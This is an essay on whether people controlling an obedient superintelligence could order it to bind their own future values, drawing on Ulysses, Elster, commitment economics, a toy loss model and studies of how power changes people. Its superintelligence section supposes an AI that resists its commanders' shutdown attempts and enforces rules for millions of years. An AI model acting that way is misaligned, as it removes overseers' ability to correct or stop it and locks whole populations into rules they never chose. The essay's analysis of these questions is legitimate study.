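# Commanders using an obedient superintelligence to bind their own future values

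## The idea of ordering an AI to hold you to your present values

In a binding order, the people who control a very capable AI instruct it to hold them to their present values, rules or limits, even against their own later orders. This is a form of self-binding, or precommitment, in which people remove or penalise some of their own future options because they expect to choose badly later. Patients do this when they leave instructions for treatment during a relapse, knowing that they will refuse it at the time (a "Ulysses contract"). The framers of some constitutions have tried something similar with clauses that no later majority may amend.

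An obedient superintelligence is an AI that is far more capable than any human and follows its commander's orders instead of acting on values of its own. The commander is the person or small group giving the orders. Nobody has built such a system. Few of the people who restrain rulers today could restrain a commander who had one, because the AI could do the work of the generals, officials and police who might otherwise refuse an order. A commander who fears what that kind of power will do to them could, while they still trust their own judgment, order the AI to restrain them later.

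The problem with such an order is that people change their values for good reasons as well as bad ones. Corruption here means a change that the earlier self had good reason to guard against, such as one caused by power, manipulation or illness. Correction means a change that comes from learning something true or reasoning better. Either kind will lead a commander to ask the AI to drop the order, quite possibly in the same words.

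Suppose a council of five people controls an obedient superintelligence, and their term ends on a fixed date. They are decent enough to worry about what they might later do, so they order the AI to prevent them from extending their rule or ever permitting torture. The AI must follow this order even if all five later ask to cancel it and give good arguments.

The council needs such an order because obedience does not protect against a bad commander. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction, changed instructions and shutdown from its commander. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) separates a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. Still, corrigibility overlaps heavily with obedience. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), an order to draw cats counts as correcting the mistake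 of not drawing cats. By the same logic, an order to stop enforcing last year's order corrects the mistake of still enforcing it. The forum post *Why should corrigible agents favor the present* starts from the intuition that the latest command should win, though it says it is unclear exactly why, whereas the council wants an AI that lets the older command win.

### Ulysses and his crew

The standard picture of self-binding comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses (the Latin name for Odysseus) about the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to a meadow heaped with the bones of men who listened before. She tells him to plug his crew's ears with wax and, if he wants to listen himself, to have the men tie him hand and foot to the mast. If he begs them to let him go, they should tie him with more rope. Ulysses changes one detail when he passes this on to the crew, saying that Circe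 told him to listen when she had left the choice to him.

Near the Sirens' island the wind drops and the men take to the oars. Ulysses kneads wax and plugs each man's ears with it, and the men tie him up. The Sirens sing to him that they know all that happened at Troy and all that happens on earth, and that every visitor goes home wiser. Ulysses wants to stay and signals with his brows for the men to untie him. Two of them, Perimedes and Eurylochus, get up and pull the ropes tighter. Once the ship is out of earshot, the crew take out the wax and untie him.

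Four parts of the story matter for a binding order: the foreseen temptation, the crew, the wax and the end of the danger.

Ulysses knew where he would be tempted and what the temptation would do to him. But the Sirens promised wisdom, so giving in would have felt like learning something. A council member who comes to believe, after years in office, that the country cannot do without the five of them will also call this a lesson of experience.

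In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) says he likes to ask his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. This was easy for Homer's crew because the earlier Ulysses had told them that the later one would plead, and what to do about it. Unlike an ordinary standing order, a binding order likewise includes instructions for what to do if the commander later tries to cancel it.

The wax protected the crew from the song that was about to overpower their captain. They could still see him nodding to be released, and that was when they needed his earlier instructions.

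The danger to Ulysses ended at a known place and within a short time, and his men untied him without asking anyone. Homer does not explain how men with wax in their ears knew that the song had faded. Any release condition needs somebody who can tell when it has been met. This is much harder for the council, because the temptation lasts as long as they hold power, and the torture clause has no end point. Release can also come too early. *Humanity needs a Ulysses Pact for AI*, a forum post that casts AI as the Siren rather than the crew, asks what would have happened if Ulysses, once untied, had ordered the ship to turn back.

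The same book of the poem has a second attempt at binding, which fails. Ulysses makes the crew swear not to touch the cattle of the sun god, and they keep the oath while the food lasts. After a month of contrary winds they are starving, and Eurylochus, the man who had tightened the ropes, persuades them that drowning is a better death than hunger. They slaughter the cattle, and Zeus vows to smash the ship. Nothing enforced the oath except the crew's own resolve. Eurylochus had a point, though, because the men were well fed when they swore the oath and were now expected to keep it while starving.

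### Elster's two accounts

The philosopher Jon Elster built a theory on the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). A perfectly rational man would not need the ropes, and a merely passive one would not think of them. Ulysses is weak and knows it, and so he reaches by a detour what he could not reach directly. Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, sets out the five conditions that Elster placed on self-binding. Write t1 for the time of binding and t2 for the time of temptation:

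1. The purpose of the act at t1 is to make a certain decision at t2 more likely. A smoker who forgets her cigarettes at home has not bound herself.
2. If the act changes the options at t2, the old ones must not all still be there.
3. The act sets up some causal process in the outside world. A private resolution does not count.
4. Binding oneself at t1 meets less resistance than the right decision at t2 would have met without it.
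5. Binding is something one does, as opposed to something one leaves undone.

The council's order meets all five conditions. The fourth best shows why the order is appealing, because the five members can give it in a minute, but giving up unlimited power on the appointed day may take more strength than they will have by then.

In *Ulysses Revisited*, the first chapter of the 2000 book, Elster also listed ways people can bind themselves. They can remove options, attach penalties to them, delay them, or keep themselves from knowing about them. In 1979 Elster thought that physically removing an option was usually unfeasible or too great a sacrifice, and that people did better to attach a penalty to it, for instance by telling friends they had quit smoking so that they would face sarcasm if they started again. For a council with a superintelligence, making an act physically impossible could be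 the easier option.

One objection to the 1979 account is especially strong for AI. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Rothwell quotes at length, considers a drinker who hands his car keys to a friend. The arrangement works only if the friend decides, at midnight, to honour the promise, so it depends on the friend's judgment and the drinker does not fully control it in advance. Rothwell answers that losing control at that moment is the whole point. That seems right about the drinker, but the dependence on someone else's judgment still matters for the council. Unlike a rope, an AI with orders to prevent "torture" and "extending our rule" has to decide whether months of solitary confinement are torture, and whether postponing an election during an epidemic extends anybody's rule, so the council would be binding itself to the AI's reading of those words.

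The 1979 book had suggested that periodic elections could be seen as the electorate's way of protecting itself against its own impulsiveness. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) still opens its chapter on constitutions with the philosopher Spinoza, who argued that a king's ministers obey him when they refuse an order that contradicts his permanent decrees, just as the crew obeyed Ulysses by leaving him tied. But by then Elster doubted that constitutions work this way. In the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000), he credits his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, with the remark that political actors never try to tie their own hands, only other people's. Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than his old view, and he points out that even Ulysses constrained others by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

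Rothwell shows that there were two separate doubts about whether a constitution binds its makers. The first was that it may bind other people instead. A single person has a part that plans ahead and can fairly claim to act for the whole, but no group in a society has that standing. A society has, in Elster's phrase, "neither an ego nor an id". The second doubt was that a constitution may fail to bind anyone, because almost nothing outside a society could make it comply. Bodies such as the International Monetary Fund can only make a breach more expensive.

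An obedient superintelligence would remove much of the doubt about enforcement, since it could serve as the missing outside enforcer. But it would make the doubt about who gets bound more serious, because people would no longer be able to ignore a bad constitution if the superintelligence enforced it.

### What the order binds, and against which changes

How serious that is depends on whom the order reaches. It may bind any of four things:

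- The commander's acts. The AI refuses to help the five stay in office and stops them if they try some other way. They remain free to think that they ought to stay.
- The commander's values. The AI keeps the five from ever wanting to stay. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, expects that people will one day be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely, and so control the values of their future selves. A zealot could make their faith immune to all evidence.
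- The commander's successors. Whoever governs after the five inherits the rule without having agreed to it.
- Everyone the commander rules. The AI enforces the council's rule on the whole population, as it would in MacAskill's example of a dominant power that gives an AI the goal of enforcing a constitution.

Seip's remark applies only weakly to an order that limits just the commander's acts, but strongly to one that governs a population. A single word can turn the first kind of order into the second. The council's clause on extending its rule limits what five people may do. The clause on torture includes the word "ever". If the AI takes that to run past the end of the council's term, the clause binds every later government, and if the AI takes "permitting" to include failing to prevent, it has to police everyone. Even within the council, a member who was outvoted on the order is constrained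 by other people's decision, as Ulysses's rowers were by his.

The kind of change the order guards against also matters. Elster's reasons for self-binding include passion, a change of preferences, and time-inconsistency, which is the tendency to abandon a plan when the time comes to carry it out, despite having learned nothing new. For a commander, it is more useful to distinguish between changes in beliefs, tastes and basic values.

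Suppose a council member comes to believe that the designated successors plan a massacre. Her values haven't changed, but leaving office on time now looks terrible to her. The order stops her from serving those values if the belief is true, but protects them as intended if a flatterer made it up. A second member has come to like the palace and the deference. This is a change of taste, and the case for self-binding is strongest here, because he might well admit that his enjoyment is no reason for anyone else to put up with his rule. A third has come to think that the suffering of enemies does not count. This is a change of basic values, and she and her earlier self no longer agree on what a mistake would be. Real cases mix these kinds of change, much as the Sirens offered Odysseus pleasure in the form of information.

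### When the crew is a superintelligence

Ulysses' crew were tired men who could restrain him for as long as it took to row past an island. Their own lives were also at stake, since they would have died on the same rocks. An obedient superintelligence has no such stake, and several of the human crew's limits would not apply to it.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), written for Forethought by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the most thorough treatment of what this makes possible. They assume only AI at about human level. Such systems would not age, and copies in many places would survive accidents and sabotage. Error-correcting codes could keep a stored statement of values intact for as long as the hardware lasts. If the working systems seemed to be drifting, someone could start up an untouched copy of the original and ask it whether they had drifted from the original values. A regime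 that already held uncontested power could also build loyal AIs in numbers that no opposition could match.

The end of ageing may be a less important difference than one would think. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer without ageing. Rulers mostly fall for other reasons, such as soldiers and security forces changing sides or standing aside. An AI that does those jobs removes this possibility, which until now has limited bad rulers and provided a way to escape bad rules.

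Such an order could last almost indefinitely. Finnveden and colleagues think that AI-run institutions could pursue a fixed set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They are less sure that AI systems would keep their values as they continue to learn. Their claim is about what is feasible, and they grant that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build something they could not later change.

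Such an order can produce lock-in. They define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at some moment if there was real uncertainty about it before, and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Change need not be impossible, so a ruler who could revise the rules but never will has also locked them in. They concede that the definition covers both rash and well-considered decisions, so calling the council's order a lock-in does not by itself show that the order is bad.

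All of this assumes that the commander cannot switch the enforcer off. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a user who has modified an AI agent to carry out a commitment could still escape it by shutting the agent down. To prevent this, the council would have to put the off switch beyond its own reach or have the AI resist any member who tried to use it. Corrigibility researchers are trying to prevent such resistance. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) explains that an AI that cannot achieve its goal once it is off has an incentive to ignore or sabotage a shutdown request, and that designing goals without this incentive is an open problem. The council's order would deliberately restore the incentive that these researchers are trying to remove.

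## Weighing protection against error: when a binding order pays

Economists have found two cases in which a rational person can benefit from having fewer options. One is when their priorities shift as a date approaches, even though they learn nothing new. The other is when their priorities stay fixed, but other people expect them to break a promise and act on that expectation. Outside these cases, a rational person should have no use for fewer options, because they can ignore the ones they don't want.

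### Plans that people will not keep

Strotz (1955) used Ulysses' instructions to his crew as the epigraph to *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He concluded that someone who chooses the best spending plan for the years ahead will generally not follow it if they remain free to reconsider, even if everything turns out as they expected.

People may abandon their earlier plans because of how they discount the future. Strotz gives the example of drinking champagne on 26 September. If the date matters to him because it is his birthday, it matters equally however far away it is. But if he gives it less weight only because it is far off, that weight will grow as the date approaches, and a plan that looked right in spring may look wrong in autumn. Strotz proved that plans stay consistent only if λ(s) = k^s for some constant k, where λ(s) is the weight a person gives to something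 s years away. This means that the weight falls by the same proportion with each additional year of delay.

Suppose a council member gives full weight to the current year and half weight to every later one. Leaving office will make her worse off by 6 in the year she goes and better off by 10 the year after. Several years ahead, she gives both half weight, so leaving is worth 5 − 3 = 2 and she favours it. When the year comes, the loss counts in full, so leaving is worth 5 − 6 = −1 and she stays.

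Strotz saw two sensible responses. A commander can precommit, or choose only among plans that she will actually follow, which might mean refusing so much power in the first place. To explain why people do not precommit more often, Strotz argued that they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will even give something up to keep their options open.

As a rule of thumb, he would also trust people's decisions about how to divide their money between two distant years, but not decisions that gave them something at once at the expense of later years. By that test, an order to leave office in five years looks good, because it gives the council nothing today. A clause that, starting tomorrow, protected the members from prosecution would look much worse.

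### Promises that nobody would believe

Even a council whose priorities never shift could gain from binding itself. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, considered a government that would prefer nobody to build houses on a flood plain, but will prefer to pay for dams if people do. People know this, so they build, and the government pays. It makes the best available choice at each point but ends up worse off than if it had banned building at the start.

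Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. A government can reduce unemployment for a while by producing more inflation than people expect. People then learn to expect the higher inflation, and the country ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment. Kydland and Prescott stress that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" for this to happen. Stokey (2003) observes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even in a society of identical households.

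A commander could easily face the same problem. Say the council offers an amnesty to armed rivals who surrender. The rivals know that once they disarm, the council will do better by arresting them, so they fight on. An amnesty that the AI enforces against the council could end the fighting. But the rivals would need to check that the order exists and that the council cannot cancel it, which would be hard when the council controls the AI.

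Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that everyone would notice a breach, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that new monetary and fiscal rules take effect only after two years. This delay still allows a government to correct a rule eventually, but removes most of what it could gain by surprise.

### What a bound agent cannot use

The drawback of binding an agent is that it cannot act on what it later learns. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models both this drawback and the benefit of binding in one savings problem. A person decides how much freedom to leave to their later self. The later self will know how badly they need money at that moment (θ), but will give the future only a fraction β of the weight that the earlier self thinks right. If c is the amount they spend at once and k is the amount they save,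 the earlier self wants to maximise the average of θU(c) + W(k), while the later self will maximise θU(c) + βW(k).

The earlier self should fix everything in advance if the later self will learn nothing, and fix nothing if there is no temptation (β = 1). Between these extremes, the best arrangement in a wide class of cases is to set a minimum level of savings and let the later self choose freely above it.

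The limit depends on what the news could justify. A tempted person with need θ makes the same request as an untempted person with need θ/β. If need varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 and β is 0.8, someone with a real need of 1.0 asks for what a need of 1.25 would justify, and such a need is possible. Above a real need of 1.2, the request would imply a need greater than 1.5, which nobody has, so there is no reason to allow it. The best minimum is stricter. It starts to bind at a real need of 1.0, because the request at that point (1.25) equals the average real need of everyone it holds back, and it therefore overrides the later self half the time.

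This suggests that the council should sort clauses by whether anything it might learn could justify an exception. If nothing it could learn would justify torture, an absolute ban gives up nothing useful. An epidemic might justify postponing an election by two months but hardly by ten years, so a cap on the delay makes more sense than a total ban on postponement. The weakness of this method is that the council has to anticipate what it might learn, and it may fail to anticipate the most important moral discoveries.

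Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the original paper's results. They showed that the best contract can include a penalty that harms the later self and benefits nobody. A council could use this by letting itself postpone the vote only if its members give up something they value.

Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, worked out how such a penalty could serve as an escape clause. A policymaker appoints a central banker who is stricter about inflation than the policymaker, but keeps the power to dismiss the banker by accepting a penalty. The banker stays strict in ordinary times, when dismissal isn't worth the penalty, but gives way in an extreme crisis, when it would be. Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, describe such a bank as responding proportionately more strongly to large shocks than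 to small ones. They also found a possible drawback of stricter commitment. Recessions since 1962 had on average reduced output more in industrialised countries with more independent central banks. This is only a correlation, and the same countries had lower inflation.

Lohmann's clause works because the policymaker's everyday temptation is small and a real crisis is large, so the penalty for dismissal deters the policymaker in ordinary times but not in a crisis. It might not work for a commander, because a council that has come to love power may want to keep it as badly as a decent council wants to stop a massacre, and would accept the same penalty.

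An outsider who could check the reasons would be more useful than a price. Amador and colleagues note that their trade-off vanishes if someone else can verify the news, because the contract can then depend on the news itself. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, studied checks that are possible but costly. If the cost is low enough, the best arrangement is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent acts freely below the threshold, and an agent whom the threshold constrains badly enough can ask for a check and get whatever the facts justify. Halac and Yared found that when checking costs more, the best arrangement may require it only for requests of middling size. A superintelligence might check the council's reasons with very little effort, though it would have to check motives as well as facts.

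### The value of waiting

A commander considering a permanent order must also decide when to give it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated an argument that he and Kenneth Arrow had made in 1974 about developing wild land. The development can't be undone, and its benefits are uncertain now but will be clear later. An owner who waits can pick whichever use turns out better, while one who decides now can only pick the use that looks better on average. The value of waiting is called option value (or quasi-option value), and it is never negative.

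Suppose a permanent clause has a 60% chance of making the council better off by 6 and a 40% chance of making it worse off by 6. Giving the order today is worth 3.6 − 2.4 = 1.2 on average. If the council will learn next year whether the clause is good, it can wait and give the order only if it is, which is worth 3.6 on average. The option value of waiting is the difference, 2.4, so the council should wait unless it would lose more than that from a year without the clause.

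Fisher stresses that the option is valuable only because the owner learns by waiting. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis likewise lists a chance to gather new information as a condition for option value, along with uncertainty and irreversibility. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) noted in *Quasi-Option Value* that this reasoning also assumes the information arrives whichever choice the owner makes. That may not hold for the council, which will find out how its successors govern only if it leaves office.

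Haubrich and Ritter (1995) apply the same reasoning to commitment itself in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*. In their model, a government can adopt a permanent zero-inflation rule in any year but can never drop it. With the numbers they chose, following the rule forever is better than never having it, whatever shock has just hit the economy. Yet the government does better to wait about 30% of the time, because it can still commit next year. When shocks are 10% more variable, that share rises to about 35%.

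The case for waiting assumes that whoever decides later will want the same things. Fisher's landowner will have the same goals next year and can use the new information to pursue them. A council that waits a year may learn a great deal but also come to like power, and it would then use what it learned for different ends. A council that expects this change has less reason to wait than the landowner does.

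### A small model

This model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the council will at some point want to revise its order. Let q be the chance that the revision is a corruption and 1 − q the chance that it is a correction. Let C be the loss if a corruption goes through, and E the loss if the order blocks a correction.

Without a binding order, every corruption takes effect, so the expected loss is qC. An absolute order blocks every revision, so the expected loss is (1 − q)E. The absolute order is better when qC exceeds (1 − q)E.

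If q = 0.3, C = 10 and E = 5, the expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 with no order and 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 with an absolute order. The absolute order is slightly worse because most wishes to revise are corrections, even though a corruption does twice as much damage as a blocked correction. The absolute order would be better if q rose above one third.

If the AI instead judges each request, it blocks a share h of corruptions and wrongly blocks a share f of corrections, so the expected loss is q(1 − h)C + (1 − q)fE. With h = 0.8 and f = 0.2, this is 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, less than half the loss from either alternative.

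The judge does not win everywhere. The table keeps the other numbers fixed and changes q.

| Chance that the wish is corruption (q) | No binding order | Absolute order | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 4.75 | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

With these error rates, the judge is the best option when q is between one ninth and two thirds. Below that range, its mistakes do more harm than the rare corruption would, and above it, the corruptions it misses do more harm than blocking everything would.

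Higher stakes also favour an absolute order or no order at all over a judge. If C is 100, because a corruption would be a catastrophe, the expected loss is 6.7 with the judge and 3.5 with the absolute order. If instead E is 100, because the order would lock in a terrible moral error, the expected loss is 14.6 with the judge and 3.0 with no order. A judge that is right four times in five is therefore better suited to ordinary policy than to the clause on torture.

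The judge also has to tell the two kinds of request apart, and refusing often doesn't make up for failing to do so. If it blocks half of all requests at random, the expected loss is 3.25, midway between the losses from the two simple choices. If corrupted members argue so well that h falls to 0.2, the loss is 3.1, which is worse than having no order.

### How long the order lasts

So far the losses have been lump sums. Suppose instead that a blocked correction causes a loss of 1 for every year the order stays in force, so that E = 5 describes a five-year order. A 50-year order then has an expected loss of 35, against 3.0 for no order. Even 35 understates the loss, because a longer order leaves more time for the council or its successors to learn that a clause was wrong.

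But C = 10 also depends on the assumption that a corrupted council does harm worth 2 a year for five years and then stops. An unbound council with an obedient superintelligence could issue a permanent order of its own. If one corrupted council in ten did this, and the harm then lasted 50 years, the average loss from a corruption would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19. The expected loss without a binding order would rise from 3.0 to 5.7. The five-year order, with an expected loss of 3.5, would then be better than no order, and the 50-year order would still be by far the worst of the three.

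The five-year order achieves this result only if the danger ends when the order does, as it would if the members really left office and lost control of the AI. If they keep control, a corrupted council can wait for the order to expire and then do as it likes.

The model most strongly supports a narrow clause that stops the council from issuing permanent orders. This clause blocks the largest corruptions. A council that has changed its mind for good reasons would lose little, since it could still adopt the new policy and renew it each year.

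### What the model leaves out

The most serious problem is that the earlier self supplies every number, because the five members estimate q and decide what counts as a loss on the day they give the order. A council of zealots might put q at 0.95, because they regard nearly any doubt about the faith as corruption, and E at 1, because they see little to learn. By their estimates, the expected loss is 0.05 with an absolute order and 9.5 with no order. Their arithmetic is as correct as the decent council's. A later council that had lost the faith would use its own numbers and get the opposite answer.

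Strotz encountered this problem in his work on savings. He described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals" and concluded that adding up their gains and losses raises the same difficulties as comparing those of different people. Philosophers dispute whether any neutral measure exists.

The judge's error rates also depend on which values the AI scores requests against. If the council's present values contain a mistake and the AI uses those values as its standard, it will classify a request to correct the mistake as corruption and block it. The council's records would then show a low f no matter how many corrections the AI had blocked.

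The model also allows only one request. Suppose a corrupted council can ask again every year, and the AI has an 80% chance of blocking each request independently. The council then has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Requiring the AI to remember earlier refusals would help, but those refusals would also count against members who had been right the first time. Corrupted members can also learn from refusals and phrase their next request like one that the AI granted.

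The model also doesn't distinguish between the people who give the order and the people who live under it. When the council sets C and E, it may count mainly its own losses, though most of the harm from a wrongly blocked correction could fall on people who had no say in the order. The model also leaves out the gain that Kydland and Prescott identified. A council that needs its rivals to believe in an amnesty has a reason to bind itself even when q is zero, and every exception it adds makes the promise harder to believe.

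Of these numbers, q is the easiest to check against outside evidence, because historians and psychologists have studied how power and time change people.

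## How power and time change people's values

Nobody seems to have directly measured what share of the changes in rulers' values are for the worse. A researcher would have to track people as they gained power, record how their values changed, and judge which changes were for the worse. The rulers might dispute those judgments. Psychologists have studied easier questions, including how ordinary people behave when an experimenter gives them power over others.

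### Experiments with real power

Powerful people who behave badly may have been that way before they gained power. To rule this out, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, assigned power at random. In their first experiment, 162 of 478 business students at a Swiss university became leaders, who decided what they and their followers would earn. For a leader with one follower, the default gave the leader 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could give up 10 points to raise the follower's pay by 20, or gain 50 points by cutting the follower's pay by 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had an extra option that gained them 150 points and cut their followers' pay by 180.

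Leaders with one follower and no extra option had an estimated 39% chance of choosing a selfish split. The chance was 61% with three followers, 59% with the extra option and 78% with both.

The second experiment is closer to the council's problem, because the leaders had endorsed a rule before they broke it. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said which split a responsible leader should choose, and only about 3% picked the selfish one. Then 168 of them led for 15 rounds. All began with one follower, but 72 chosen at random gained two more after five rounds and a more lucrative selfish option after ten. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish split beforehand, 47% of those without added power never chose a selfish split in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with added power.

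Leaders who scored high on honesty in a personality test behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Added power affected leaders with high testosterone more than twice as much as it affected those with low testosterone.

This is weaker evidence of changed values than it looks. When a leader had three followers, the basic selfish split took 20 points from each follower instead of 60, and the extra option tripled what the leader could gain. Someone whose values never changed might refuse 50 points and accept 150. More than half of the leaders without added power also broke the rule they had endorsed, so opportunity alone explains much of the bad behaviour. That would justify an order limiting what the council can do, but not an order freezing its values.

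In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues ran a similar game and also examined how the leaders reasoned about moral questions. Leaders with more followers relied less on moral principles. Having more options also made selfish behaviour easier. Power may therefore affect how people think as well as what they have the opportunity to do.

Character may matter more than the Swiss results suggest. In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles and colleagues (2012) studied moral identity, or how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly. Feeling powerful also made the first group less alert to moral considerations and the second group more alert.

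This is hard to reconcile with the finding that honesty gave no protection. The two teams measured different traits. DeCelles and colleagues also studied the feeling of power, whereas the Swiss leaders controlled real money. Bendahan and colleagues distrust experiments in which people imagine or remember being powerful, because participants may guess what the experimenter expects and have little at stake. Even a council that is confident of its good character should not rely on it alone.

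### What the larger reviews found

Reviews that pool many experiments do not support a general law that power corrupts. The largest, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), combined 1,712 results from studies with nearly 270,000 participants. The results supported the theory that power draws people's attention to rewards and loosens their restraint, while a lack of power makes them watch for threats. Power affected behaviour more through people's feelings than through their thinking.

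In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), Tyler Sabey, who led the review, says power, like caffeine, strengthens what is already there. The review found that powerful people were more likely to help others and speak up, but power was also associated with aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment.

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 48 papers covering 14,871 people and found that a temporary sense of power had no significant overall effect on prosocial behaviour, such as helping and sharing. Good and bad effects may have cancelled out, as Sabey's account would predict, or the experiments may have been too mild to change anyone. *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025) found that people in high-power roles were more willing than those in low-power roles to help or prevent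 harm when doing so would damage their own reputation.

*Differentiating the Effects of Power and Status on Unethical Behavior*, a review that drew on 132 samples, separated power from status, meaning respect from other people. Power made unethical behaviour more likely and status made it less likely, in both cases by affecting moral thinking. This is worrying because a commander with an obedient superintelligence could have enormous power without anyone's respect.

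So q, the chance that a wish to revise the order is a corruption, depends heavily on who the commander is. The stakes in the experiments were also far lower than in ruling a country. Bendahan's leaders controlled the pay of at most three fellow students and took home less than $100 each.

### How badly people foresee their own change

People's values also change for reasons other than power. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, so that 30-year-olds looking ahead and 40-year-olds looking back described the same decade of life.

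In the study of values, 2,717 people rated how important ten ideals, such as security, success and pleasure, were to them. People of all ages predicted less change than people ten years older remembered, although the gap was smaller among older participants. In standardised terms, the gap was about three times as large for values as for personality. People seem to recognise that they have changed but expect to change little from now on.

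In another of their experiments, with 170 people, some said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others would pay only $80 to see, in the coming week, the band that had been their favourite ten years before. An order to enforce all of a commander's present values for decades would be similar, because the commander would give up a great deal of freedom for convictions that may not last.

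The study's sample was skewed, since most participants came through the website of a French television programme about happiness, and about 80% were women. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of their past selves instead of following them over time. The original paper had already partly addressed this by comparing its results with a survey that tested 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where higher numbers mean less change, actual personality change scored 0.52, remembered change 0.51 and predicted change 0.65. This suggests that people remembered change about correctly but predicted too little of it. The comparison covered only personality, however, so the result for values still depends on memory.

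Berreby reports a subtler objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Suppose each of a person's five favourite things has a 30% chance of changing. The best guess about each is that it will stay the same, even though there is an 83% chance that at least one will change. Someone who predicts no change five times may therefore be reasoning well. But this does not fully explain the results, because Quoidbach and colleagues also asked 1,163 people how much they would change "as a person" and found the same gap.

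Later researchers followed people over time, although the largest survey was about life satisfaction. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, used three rounds of answers from 2,390 Americans. They found that 38% had predicted the right amount of change, 26% too much and 36% too little, and concluded that most people did not have the illusion. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed data from the same survey and concluded that people did underestimate how much they would change. They argued that averages hide this because one person's rise cancels out another's fall.

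A smaller study comes closest to what the council needs to know. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months, measuring personality and values. On most measures, about as many people declined as improved, but few had expected to decline. In the group followed for a year, people whose personality scores fell had predicted an average rise of nearly 4 points out of 100, but dropped by 12. Those whose scores rose had predicted a gain of about 8 points and gained 13.

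Measurement error may explain part of this apparent underestimation of change. People who took the short personality test twice within two weeks gave somewhat different answers, and these differences count as actual change but do not affect predictions. The exception to the pattern was a longer test with steadier scores. The study also counted a rise in almost any value as an improvement, because a separate group of people had said they would welcome it. A student who came to care more about power would therefore have been counted as improving. In the second group, letting participants decide what counted as an improvement did not change the overall result.

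If the pattern is real, a council that relies on introspection will probably set q too low, because its members will foresee becoming wiser but not becoming worse. They might learn more by asking how they changed in their last important job than by imagining how they will change in the next one. Molouki and colleagues found that people were fairly balanced in recalling their past improvements and declines, though they understated the size of both.

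### Whether power goes to the wrong people

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that the people likely to become global dictators are more likely than others to have "dark tetrad" traits: narcissism, Machiavellianism (a cold readiness to manipulate people), psychopathy and sadism. He thinks they would be more likely than an average person to do something extremely bad, such as torturing their enemies for entertainment. A binding order from such a person would protect cruel values from later improvement.

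The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. MacAskill's bibliography includes two articles on the psychology of dictators, but no study comparing people who gained power with rivals who failed. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* describes research in which people who scored high on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy tended to score low on honesty and humility. It adds that such people will do almost anything for wealth and dominance. But others may recognize these traits and keep them out of power.

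Even if rulers have these traits, power may have caused some of them. Mead et al. (2018) tested this with 206 people. The experimenters told each participant that they had the best leadership score, but told only half that they would be the boss of a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards, according to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*. Among people with high testosterone, this power increased the part of narcissism that involves entitlement and exploiting others. A sitting dictator's personality is therefore poor evidence of what he was like before he took power.

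Even strong selection could leave most commanders without these traits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of people have them in a severe form and are ten times as likely as anyone else to gain sole power. They would then make up about 17% of commanders. That is alarming in people who might rule the world, but the other 83% would still have to worry about what power might do to them. The route to power also matters, because a board that appoints the head of an AI company may select for different traits than a civil war does.

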